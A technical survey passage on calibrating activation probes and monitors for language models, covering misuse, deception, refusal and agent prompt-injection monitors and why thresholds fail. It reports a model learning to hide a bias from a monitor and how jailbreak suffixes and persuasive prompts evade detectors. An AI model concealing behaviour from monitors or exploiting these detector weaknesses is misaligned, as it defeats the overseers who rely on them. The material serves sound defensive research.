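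While the model writes, the software also keeps a running average in which the newest window counts for only 10%. A brief peak therefore moves the score less than a long run of suspicious text.

### Results on biology and chemistry

With Llama-3.1-8B, switching from SWiM to SC-TopK raised the mean AUROC on two biology test sets from 97.40% to 98.21%. The gain was much larger at low false-positive rates. Log-space AUROC, roughly the average detection rate over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, rose from 65.35% to 82.15%.

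At a false-positive rate of 1%, He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in the detection rate over SWiM. They probably mean percentage points, since they describe the rise in log-space AUROC as 16.80%. In that case, SWiM detected at most 64.45% of the harmful exchanges, despite its AUROC of 97.40%. If the improvement is relative, the upper limit is about 74%.

The researchers set each threshold on the test's own benign examples, so the false-positive rate is 1% both before and after. This means the comparison doesn't show how often a gate calibrated on general conversations would fire on scientists' conversations. The researchers' chemistry results give some indication, because they compare the same harmful requests with several kinds of benign text. The table shows log-space AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B as a percentage. Kramár and colleagues preferred the rolling-window probe for detecting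 cyberattacks.

| Benign inputs | Softmax | Rolling-window attention | SWiM | SC-TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions (MMLU) | 78.29 | 96.36 | 99.84 | 99.87 |
| Users' chats on other subjects | 83.81 | 77.04 | 83.72 | 87.63 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 65.08 | 64.43 | 75.73 | 81.19 |
| Users' chats about chemistry | 65.84 | 64.39 | 63.88 | 68.00 |

A developer who validated SC-TopK on exam questions would see almost no errors, even though many of those questions are about chemistry. Real users' chemistry questions were much harder to distinguish from harmful requests. The gap between the two kinds of user chat is more direct evidence that the score partly reflects subject, because both come from WildChat.

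The biology results also suggest that probe scores mix subject matter with intent. The rolling-window probe had a log-space AUROC of 93.41% when the benign examples were general conversations, but only 19.58% on a set where both the harmful and the benign conversations were about biology. For SC-TopK, the figures were 96.00% and 68.29%. The harmful examples also differed between the two sets, so the change in benign text may not explain the whole drop.

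Validation on general conversations does little to show whether a probe detects harmful intent or just subject matter, because few of the benign examples concern biology or chemistry. Testing this requires benign inputs that share the vocabulary of harmful ones. He and colleagues made 448 such inputs by putting 64 sensitive terms into innocent requests, such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the original biology tests. SC-TopK still beat SWiM, by 1.53 points with Llama and 2.66 with Qwen3-8B.

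Most of the probes, including SC-TopK, still wrongly flagged questions about strategy in a video game that simulates an epidemic. SC-TopK also did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, which can produce high scores in many windows. Requiring high scores in several windows does not help if the subject matter raises the score in all of them.

### Whether more training data would help

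He and colleagues argue that a lack of benign examples cannot fully explain the false positives, because Cunningham and colleagues still saw them after training on a substantial amount of benign scientific text. He and colleagues also found that the training objective matters. For biology with Llama, averaging the top eight windows raised log-space AUROC from 65.35% to 78.83%, and adding a penalty on isolated peaks raised it to 82.15%.

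This is good evidence that better training methods help, but weaker evidence about the limits of more data, because He et al. did not add benign expert text in stages to see whether the errors kept falling. A fine-tuned language model, which can combine words in far more complex ways than a weighted average, also did worse on the innocent prompts with sensitive terms, so the aggregation method is unlikely to be the only cause. The researchers also used their test sets to compare settings such as the number of windows, which may make SC-TopK's advantage look slightly larger than it is.

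### Apollo Research's deception probe

Probes for deception have a similar problem, because a model can write about lying, play a liar or recite a false statement without trying to mislead anyone. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a widely used deception probe. They trained one version on pairs of responses in which they had told the model to be honest or deceptive about simple facts, and another on role-playing scenarios. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, describe the results as strong and often better than methods that examine only the model's text. The AUROC reached 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B.

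Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues described a threshold that would give a 1% false-positive rate on chat data unrelated to deception. The probe averages its token scores over a response, so the threshold should be the 99th percentile of these averages. But *Did you lie?* (2026), which includes a replication, reports that the released code uses the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled from all responses. The replication matched the published performance only when the threshold was calculated the same way.

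The two methods can give very different thresholds because averages vary less than individual scores. Suppose token scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 99th percentile is about 2.33 for single tokens but only about 0.23 for the averages of 100-token responses. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, if 1% of token scores exceed a threshold, usually fewer than 1% of response averages will. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues noted that small changes, such as the choice of layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

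Other deception probes are sensitive to the threshold too. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification, but when the threshold flagged only 1%, it detected just 18.9%. If the gate checks every turn, false alarms add up as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. At 1% per turn, with 20 turns and independent errors, about 18% of innocent runs would have at least one false alarm.

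### What deception probes respond to

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested Apollo's probes on responses that resemble deception but were not meant to mislead. Some were sarcastic, and others came from a game in which players give only wrong answers. In further tests, the model spoke as a medieval peasant or an alien, or repeated a deceptive line as an actor or translator. The probes often had high false-positive rates on these responses. According to Gupta and colleagues, the developers acknowledge that the probes can respond to subjects related to deception rather than to deception itself.

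Ordinary chat data can't reveal this problem because it contains few personas, jokes or discussions of lying. The benign examples in a validation set may therefore include none of these, while many of the deceptive examples include them.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates the effect of a persona on probe scores from the effect of a false answer. With Llama-3.3-70B, the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions scored 0.862, where 1 is perfect, when true and false answers came from different system prompts. When both came from the same prompt, which gave the model a persona that makes false claims, the probe's score fell to 0.438. The score of the probe trained on role-playing fell less, from 0.941 to 0.819. The first probe's apparent success at detecting false answers therefore depended largely on differences between the prompts.

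Instructions to lie can raise a probe's score even when the model tells the truth. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes, using factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. On the two models where Kumar checked these examples separately, the AUROC was at least 0.998 whether or not the model gave a false answer. The probes may detect an intention to deceive, or only the instruction to lie.

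The probes also transferred poorly between types of deception. On the largest model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, a benchmark of answers that contradict what the model appears to believe, so an honest answer outscored a deceptive one about 85% of the time. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares probes based on different descriptions of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies, and finds that their scores form five clusters. Transfer may be poor because a single deception score combines several signals that do not always rise together.

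More varied training data helped with one of these factors, writing style. Changes in style, such as pirate speech or academic prose, reduced the probes on Kumar's largest model to chance. Kumar then added four styles to the training data, each with both honest and deceptive answers. On four other styles, the retrained probes had a mean AUROC of 0.979 with the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 with the 27-billion-parameter one. But the honest and deceptive examples still came from different instructions, so these scores don't show that the probes could distinguish an instruction to lie from an actual lie. AUROC also doesn't give the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

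### Deciding what counts as deception

A developer can measure false positives only after deciding which responses count as honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with enough confidence. They want to detect strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. But many test examples could be role-play or a learned reflex, and some prompts may change what the model appears to believe, so that its false answer is not a lie.

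One example from Smith and colleagues is a model that summarises loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the other nationalities more critically, which hid the bias from the monitor. The researchers consider it unclear whether a deception detector should fire here, because the model might be planning to conceal the bias or might simply have learned to use harsher words for some applicants.

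This also complicates the results from Gupta and colleagues. An alarm on an actor reciting a lie is a mistake if the gate is meant to detect attempts to mislead the user, but not if it is meant to detect every statement the model has reason to consider false. A developer has to choose between these definitions before setting a threshold.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), which makes a more favourable case for deception probes, uses a test that keeps the subject fixed. The researchers selected exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards another answer. They sampled up to 16 responses to each hinted question to get an honest and a deceptive response to the same prompt. A probe can't separate such a pair by subject or instructions. It might still separate them by detecting whether the model followed the hint, since only the deceptive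 responses follow it. A further control would use hints that point to the correct answer, so that following the hint no longer meant giving a false answer.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Gates that detect harmful requests can also mix a request's harmfulness with the model's tendency to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* finds that activations at the last token of the user's message mainly group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the template that the software adds to every message, they group by whether the model will refuse. Removing those template tokens lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 96.0% to 58.9%.

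To test whether the two signals have different effects, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No". The average cosine similarity between the directions was only about 0.1 on Llama 2.

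In most validation sets, the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so a gate can do well by detecting either harmfulness or refusal. These signals differ on harmless prompts that the model refuses, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. A gate that uses the refusal signal, like AltSteer's or HiddenDetect, would probably fire on these prompts. If the intervention is a refusal, this makes no difference, because the model would have refused anyway. But the gate would be no use for correcting such refusals.

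The opposite case matters more for safety. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place, so a gate based only on refusal could miss them. Persuasive prompts can also weaken the harmfulness signal. Latent Guard uses only that signal, which may be why it missed most persuasive prompts on Llama 2. It detected 65.0% of them on Llama 3 and 75.0% on Qwen2.

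Latent Guard correctly classified 100% of wrongly refused harmless prompts on Llama 2, 78.5% on Llama 3 and 91.6% on Qwen2. It also correctly classified 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%, respectively, of the plainly worded harmful requests that the models had answered. Using harmfulness instead of refusal therefore helped with harmless prompts on all three models, but Latent Guard still missed over 40% of the answered harmful requests on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

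## Agent monitors: thresholds that too little data could not support

A developer can also have too few benign examples to set a threshold. This happens easily with agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser. One task can produce dozens of scores, so a data set with thousands of rows may cover only a few dozen separate tasks. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation probes as alarms in four settings, two of which involved agents. Gao set each threshold using only calibration data and kept it fixed during the test. One setting had too little data to support any threshold, and no probe met all of Gao's conditions in any of the four.

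### Counting false alarms per task

A false alarm that interrupts a task disrupts the user about as much whichever attempt triggers it, so the rate that matters is the share of benign tasks with at least one alarm. If a probe fires on 5% of benign attempts and an agent makes ten attempts at each task, the formula that also describes long prompts and MultiMax probes gives a per-task rate of 40.1%. With 20 attempts, the rate is 64.2%.

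Those figures assume that the errors are independent. Without that assumption, the rate for ten attempts could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten attempts at a task trigger the gate together, to 50%, if no task has more than one alarm. The rate per attempt is 5% across that whole range, and the AUROC per attempt can also be the same, so neither determines the rate per task. More attempts at the same tasks would only make the estimate of the rate per attempt more precise.

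Gao's remedy is to give each task a single score, the highest that any of its safe attempts receives:

Z = max(S₁, …, Sₙ).

The gate fires on at least one of a task's safe attempts exactly when Z, the highest score among them, is above the threshold. A threshold that 5% of these maxima exceed therefore gives at least one false alarm on 5% of tasks. With ten independent safe attempts per task, the gate fires on only about 0.5% of individual attempts.

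Detection uses the highest score among a task's unsafe attempts. If an agent behaves safely on some attempts at a task and unsafely on others, the task counts towards both rates.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Suppose a developer has m independent benign tasks and puts the threshold at the highest of their scores. Let α be the false-positive budget, and call a score extreme if it belongs to the top α of all benign scores. The threshold is too low only if none of the m scores is extreme. Each score has a probability of 1 − α of not being extreme, so the chance of this is (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the developer needs

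m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% budget and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 58.4, so the minimum is 59 tasks. The table lists the minimum for other budgets.

| False-positive budget | 90% confidence | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

With more data, the developer can use a lower threshold, such as the second- or third-highest score. Statisticians call a score at a given rank an order statistic. The r-th highest score is too low a threshold if fewer than r of the m scores are extreme, and the probability of that is at most

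Σ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over j from 0 to r − 1,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of m. The developer takes the largest r that keeps the sum at or below δ. With 100 benign tasks and a 5% budget, the sum is 3.7% for the second-highest score and 11.8% for the third-highest, so the threshold goes at the second-highest. Tied scores only make the rule more cautious, provided that the gate fires only on scores strictly above the threshold.

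Tong, Feng and Li (2016) proposed this rule in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, after showing how often the usual method exceeds the allowed false-positive rate. They simulated 1,000 data sets, each with about 500 benign examples, and set a threshold for each so that at most 5% of those examples exceeded it. About half of the thresholds had an actual false-positive rate above 5%.

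Conformal calibration has the same weakness because its guarantee holds only on average. With 100 benign tasks and a 5% budget, it would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which has a 44% chance of being too low to meet the budget. The order-statistic rule limits that chance to δ, but it sets a higher threshold and therefore causes more misses. It also assumes that the calibration tasks and later tasks are independent draws from one source, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

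The minimum applies only to benign examples that the developer kept out of training. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that the amount of training data affects the quality of the scores, and so the number of misses, but not the control of false alarms.

### Results in the four settings

Two of Gao's settings involve single requests. Models Under Pressure tests whether a monitor can recognise high-stakes requests, and LASR tests whether it can predict a small Llama model's refusals before the model writes anything. The other two involve agents. In AgentDojo, an agent reads a tool result that contains a prompt injection, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's instruction. Gao ran each AgentDojo task ten times. In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent uses customer-management software through a browser, and the monitor predicts whether the task will fail.

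The table compares a monitor that uses only visible text, a probe on activations, and a combination of the two. Except on Models Under Pressure, the text monitor includes forecasts from a second language model with 14 billion parameters. False-positive and detection rates are percentages.

| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False positives, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
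|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Text | 0.940 | 0.3 | 37.8 | 5.0 | 66.6 |
| Models Under Pressure | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 2.0 | 64.6 |
| Models Under Pressure | Both | 0.957 | 0.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 | 74.2 |
| LASR | Text | 0.899 | 4.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 74.1 |
| LASR | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8 | 71.9 | 8.7 | 77.8 |
| LASR | Both | 0.935 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 9.1 | 78.2 |
| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
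| AgentDojo | Activations | 0.803 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 18.7 | 52.6 |
| AgentDojo | Both | 0.799 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 57.9 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Text | 0.850 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Activations | 0.874 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Both | 0.871 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Gao distinguishes between too little calibration data, overlapping scores, and a difference between the calibration and test populations. Collecting more calibration data reliably fixes only the first.

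ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent benign units for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-positive budget or the 59 needed for a 5% budget. The procedure therefore set the threshold to infinity. The gate could never fire, so its false-positive rate was zero, which Gao rightly does not count as a success. Counting rows instead of independent units would have hidden the shortage. The test set, for example, had 2,237 rows but only 28 benign units.

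The shortage also depends on how much confidence the developer wants. At 90% confidence, 22 benign units are enough for a 10% budget, so the same data would have supported a threshold. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 90% as the default for the order-statistic rule.

A small calibration set can also reduce detection when a threshold exists. Models Under Pressure had 69 benign calibration inputs, so the 5% budget required a threshold at the highest of their scores. On average, only about one new benign input in 70 would exceed it. The combined monitor's realised false-positive rate was 0.7%, and it detected 64.2% of high-stakes requests despite an AUROC of 0.957. Its threshold for the 10% budget was lower, giving a realised rate of 2.3% and 74.2% detection. A threshold with a realised rate of 5% would be lower still, so it would detect at least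 74.2%. The shortage of calibration data therefore reduced detection by at least ten percentage points.

**Overlapping scores.** LASR had 372 benign calibration requests, but its probe still detected only 71.9% of the requests that the model later refused. When Gao dropped the confidence margin and set the threshold at the nominal 5% level, detection rose only to 74.8%. More calibration data would have helped little, because too many benign requests score higher than the refused requests that the probe still missed.

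A different training objective might reduce this overlap. Gao retrained the LASR monitor to rank well only at false-positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-positive budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false positives fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This test was exploratory and used data Gao had already examined. A separate version for the 5% budget reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

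AgentDojo's benign test tasks seem to have come from a different population than its calibration tasks. There were 100 benign calibration tasks, enough for both budgets. At the 10% budget, the threshold was the fifth-highest calibration score, so four of the 100 tasks exceeded it. In the test, 14 of 75 benign tasks (18.7%) did. Gao calculates that this many would exceed it only about 0.17% of the time if both sets came from the same population. The text and combined monitors each fired on 15 of the 75.

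This is good evidence of a shift, though Gao's probability may be too low. The calibration and test sets contained different user tasks, but several AgentDojo cases can share one user task and differ only in the injection. If such cases tend to score similarly, 100 of them contain less information than 100 independent ones, and chance could produce larger overruns than Gao's calculation implies.

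Most of the relevant AgentDojo scores were in a narrow range. The threshold was the second-highest calibration score for the 5% budget and the fifth-highest for the 10% budget. Only three of the 100 calibration tasks scored above the lower threshold but no higher than the upper one, compared with 14 of the 75 benign test tasks and 18 of the 38 tasks with an unsafe attempt. Raising the budget from 5% to 10% therefore increased the probe's detections from two of the 38 to 20. Another version, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts but detected none of the 38 at the 5% budget.

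Results also differed between kinds of task, which the overall rates did not show. At the 5% budget, every correct alarm came from tasks that used the messaging service Slack. Both of the text monitor's false alarms also came from Slack tasks, so its false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

These tests were small. The 95% confidence interval for detecting two of 38 tasks runs from 0.6% to 17.8%, and AgentDojo had fewer than the 40 unsafe tasks that Gao had required in advance. The result also depends on counting ten attempts as one task. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per task, the text monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget rose from 5.3% to 35.7%, though only 14 tasks then had an unsafe attempt.

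Gao, the paper's only author, did not choose the settings at random, so the study can't show how often probes fail in general. Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% budget by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and 11 on LASR. None of the monitors reached the 80% detection Gao required at both budgets. However, Gao did not measure what a false alarm or a human review costs, and depending on those costs, a monitor that detects 72% of its targets with 2% false positives might well be worth using.

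### Learn-then-Test

The order-statistic rule controls one error rate. A developer may also want to guarantee a minimum detection rate, which pulls the threshold in the opposite direction. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method that can control several error rates at once and returns no threshold when none qualifies.

For each threshold in a list of candidates, the method tests whether the calibration data contradict the assumption that the true error rate is above the target. Suppose the target is a 5% false-positive rate and a candidate fires on four of 200 benign tasks. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of four or fewer false alarms, which is the p-value, would be about 2.6%. This is low enough to certify the candidate at a significance level of 5%. If a candidate fires on none of m tasks, its p-value is (1 − α)ᵐ, which gives the same minimum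 of 59 tasks as before.

Testing many candidates gives an unsafe one more chances to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of candidates. With ten candidates, each needs a p-value of 0.5% or less, which lowers the limit from four false alarms in 200 to two. MERA's rule for choosing α makes a similar allowance for the number of values tried. A less conservative option is to fix an order in advance, for example from the highest threshold to the lowest, and stop at the first failure. Each candidate can then be tested at the full 5%.

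With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold meets the target, so the developer can use the same calibration data to pick the one with the highest detection rate without weakening the guarantee. Like the order-statistic rule, the method assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the calibration set.

### Probes that predict robot failures

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, applied Learn-then-Test to robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their probe reads the model's activations at every step and raises an alarm when its score reaches a threshold. The researchers set targets for the maximum share of successful episodes with a false alarm and the minimum share of failures with an alarm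 no later than the robot's mistake.

They did 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark, each time leaving some tasks out of training and calibration. For comparison, they calibrated the same probe with a conformal method that uses the highest score from each successful episode. This method returned a threshold in every run, but it has no detection target. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the realised false-positive rate met its target. For Learn-then-Test, the percentages cover only the runs in which it certified a threshold.

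| False-positive target | Detection target | Runs certified | Learn-then-Test: seen tasks | Learn-then-Test: unseen tasks | Conformal: seen tasks | Conformal: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 0 of 14 | – | – | 57 | 50 |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 100 | 86 | 57 | 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 100 | 71 | 57 | 21 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 100 | 75 | 57 | 7 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 100 | 86 | 57 | 0 |
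| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 100 | 60 | 64 | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 100 | 40 | 71 | 0 |

For false-positive targets of 15% or more, Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in four to seven of the 14 runs. That count partly reflects the researchers' choice to report the highest detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the runs.

The small calibration sets, each with only 66 to 90 successful episodes, help explain the refusals. The researchers started their search from 40 points along the list of thresholds, which reduced the significance level at each point from 10% to 0.25%. By the minimum-sample formula, certifying a 10% false-positive rate at that level takes at least 57 successful episodes with no false alarms. A threshold high enough to meet that requirement would also have to catch enough failures in time.

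Podolinsky and colleagues write that methods which always return a threshold can give a false sense of safety. On seen tasks, though, the conformal method roughly met its guarantee, with false-positive rates averaging 19.2% for the 20% target and 9.3% for the 10% target. A rate that averages just under its target will still exceed it in many individual runs, as in Tong and colleagues' simulation.

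Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks. Learn-then-Test met its false-positive target more often there, largely because its thresholds were more conservative. At the 20% target, its false-positive rate averaged 10.4% on seen tasks, so it was still below the target when it rose to 15.5% on unseen ones. The conformal method's rate rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. The more conservative thresholds also reduced timely detection on unseen tasks to 37.0%, compared with 61.8% for the conformal method.

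A developer could have obtained error rates similar to Learn-then-Test's by setting the conformal method's target to 10% instead of 20%. On unseen tasks, the 10% target gave 15.6% false positives and 35.3% timely detection, although these averages cover all 14 runs and the Learn-then-Test averages cover only seven. The figures for unseen tasks are rough because the 14 runs used only ten different sets of unseen tasks. The more distinctive benefit of Learn-then-Test is that it shows before deployment when the data cannot support the targets.

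Certifying both rates also gives a lower bound on the share of alarms that are correct. If a fraction π of episodes fail, and the targets are a false-positive rate of at most α and a detection rate of at least β, that share is at least

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Podolinsky and colleagues report a bound of 70.7% for targets of 20% and 35%. The bound is this high only because the robot failed in more than half of its episodes in this benchmark.

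## What the cases share: why one cutoff cannot serve several causes

In each of the six cases, the data the gate later received differed from the data a developer started with, and the difference altered the scores. The table gives one result from each case.

| Case | What the score measured | Source of the threshold | What changed in use | Error that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST refusal gate | Alignment with a direction that separates harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions | The same prompts and instructions | Mathematics questions | Wrong firings; Llama-3.1 solved 0.4% of GSM8K problems instead of 74.6% |
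| COBRAS nearest-neighbour gate | Distance from the activations of false answers | Activations at the end of an answer | Activations at the end of a prompt | Too little steering; at τ = 0.95, LLaMA scored 54.8% on TruthfulQA instead of 68.1% |
| MTK jailbreak detector | How unusual a prompt looks beside reference prompts | 200 curated Dolly prompts | Real users' prompts | Up to 27.2% false alarms on a 5% budget |
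| Google's 20-head MultiMax probe | The highest token scores in a prompt | Short prompts | Prompts of about 900,000 tokens | 82.14% false alarms |
| Biology misuse probes | Subject matter mixed with intent | Benign examples in each test set | Benign conversations about biology instead of general ones | Overlapping scores; one probe's log-space AUROC fell from 93.41% to 19.58% |
| AgentDojo monitor | The risk that an agent obeys an injected instruction | 100 benign tasks | Different user tasks | 18.7% false alarms on a 10% budget |

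He and colleagues set each biology threshold on benign examples from the test set itself, so their probes made errors even with the cutoff in the right place. For MTK and AgentDojo, the cutoff was in the wrong place for the new inputs. The difference matters because moving the cutoff helps only with a threshold failure, where the detector still ranks harmful inputs above benign ones. In a score failure, harmful and benign inputs get the same scores for different reasons, so no cutoff can separate them.

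### Threshold failure

Suppose that a detector's scores on benign calibration inputs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A 1% budget puts the cutoff at 2.33. If the benign inputs in use have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the gate fires on a share

1 − Φ((2.33 − μ)/σ)

of them, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the mean rises by 1, the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 9.2%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.5, the rate is 18.8%.

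The rate exceeds a stricter budget by a larger factor. The same rise of 1 in the mean produces a rate of 26% under a 5% budget, about five times the budget, and a rate of 1.8% under a 0.1% budget, 18 times the budget.

Shifts of this size are realistic. If MTK's benign scores followed bell curves of equal width, a rise in the mean of only about 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations would produce its false-positive rates of 11.6% to 27.2% on real users' prompts. The jump in the MultiMax probe's rate on long prompts would require a rise of about 3.2 standard deviations.

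Recalibrating on benign inputs like the new ones brings false positives back within budget, but the detector then usually catches fewer harmful inputs, as happened with the jailbreak detectors. The next table adds harmful inputs whose scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Benign scores in use | False positives at the old cutoff | AUROC | New cutoff for a 1% budget | Detection at the new cutoff |
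|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1% | 0.998 | 2.33 | 95% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 9.2% | 0.983 | 3.33 | 75% |
| Mean 1, standard deviation 1.5 | 18.8% | 0.952 | 4.49 | 31% |

If the harmful scores also rise by 1, the cutoff of 3.33 detects 95% of them, and recalibration doesn't lower the detection rate. A developer can't tell from benign inputs alone whether this will happen, so they also need harmful examples from the new setting.

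Assuming that scores follow bell curves can make a cutoff seem to miss fewer attacks than it does. For the SAA family of jailbreaks on Llama-2, two bell curves of equal width with MTK's AUROC would give about 73% detection at MTK's measured false-positive rate, but the actual rate was 11.4%. Tehabsim and colleagues made the same comparison for several attack families and concluded that detection depends on where a family's scores cluster as well as on how well the detector ranks them.

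### Score failure

Now take a detector whose score depends on two properties of a request:

s = 2·intent + 2·topic + noise.

Intent is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a benign one. Topic is 1 for a request full of technical terms and 0 for one in everyday words. The noise follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The developer validates the detector on harmful technical requests, which score 4 on average, and benign everyday requests, which score 0 on average. A cutoff of 2 is four standard deviations from both averages, so the gate misclassifies only about three requests in 100,000.

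Users also send the other two combinations.

| Request | Average score | Share above 2 | Share above 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, everyday words | 0 | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| Benign, technical | 2 | 50% | 1% |
| Harmful, everyday words | 2 | 50% | 1% |
| Harmful, technical | 4 | 99.997% | 95% |

Benign technical requests and harmful everyday ones have identical score distributions. At any cutoff c, the gate fires on the same share of each group, 1 − Φ((c − 2)/0.5), so its false-positive rate on the benign technical requests equals its detection rate on the harmful everyday ones. With a cutoff low enough to catch 90% of the harmful everyday requests, the gate would also fire on 90% of vaccine researchers' questions.

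The validation data can't show this, because intent and topic always occur together in it. A detector with a weight of 4 on intent and 0 on topic would produce the same validation scores, and so would one with 0 on intent and 4 on topic, which responds only to technical vocabulary.

Adding the two missing groups to the test set reveals the problem, but the overall AUROC understates it. With equal numbers of all four kinds of request, the AUROC drops from almost 1 to 0.87, which many developers would accept. The AUROC for separating benign technical requests from harmful everyday ones is 0.5.

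Measuring intent separately solves the problem. If a second detector responds only to intent, with the same noise, its scores average 0 for both benign groups and 2 for both harmful ones. A cutoff of 1.16 then gives a 1% false-positive rate and 95% detection whatever the topic. To train such a detector, the developer needs examples of all four kinds of request, so that topic no longer predicts the label.

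Another option is to keep the original score, detect the topic separately, and use a cutoff of 1.16 for everyday requests and 3.16 for technical ones. This gives the same error rates as long as the topic detector makes no mistakes.

Reducing the influence of topic improves detection gradually. If its weight falls from 2 to 1, a cutoff that fires on 1% of benign technical requests detects 37% of harmful everyday ones. At a weight of 0.5, such a cutoff detects 75%. The training changes in SC-TopK probably help partially in the same way, since they make the score depend less on isolated technical terms.

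He and colleagues also found some evidence that their probes respond to more than the spelling of those terms. They trained probes on the original models and tested them on versions fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers that replace individual characters. The probes still reached an AUROC of about 98.9%. But a cipher leaves the subject of a conversation unchanged, so the probes could have detected the subject rather than the intent.

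### A test that tells them apart

A developer can find out which failure has occurred by resetting the cutoff for the inputs that cause trouble and checking whether detection recovers. This requires a sample of the kind of benign input that sets off the gate, such as scientists' questions, and a sample of the kind of harmful input that the gate misses. The developer sets a cutoff that meets the false-positive budget on part of the benign sample, confirms the rate on the rest, then measures detection on the harmful sample.

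After the reset, detection is 75% in the bell-curve example with a higher benign mean, which points to a threshold failure. In the intent-and-topic example, detection is 1%, the same as the false-positive rate, so the detector separates the two groups no better than chance.

The benign sample must include inputs of that kind on which the gate did not fire, because a sample of only past false alarms would have unusually high scores and push the cutoff too high. The developer must also keep these samples separate from the general test set, where many easy inputs could hide the result.

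Tehabsim and colleagues similarly distinguish what they call ranking failures from operating-point failures. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect's AUROC for SAA prompts was only 0.090 and the linear probe's was 0.586, so recalibrating either detector would do little to improve SAA detection. On the same model, MTK ranked SAA prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.918, but detected only 0.2% of them at the 5% budget.

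MTK's results also show that the boundary between the two failures is not sharp. Tehabsim and colleagues appended suffixes from the SAA attack to 850 harmful requests. On Llama-2, MTK detected 11.2% of the requests with a suffix and 93.5% without one. On Llama-3, the rates were 0.7% and 96.9%. The requests were the same each time, so the suffixes made them harder to detect.

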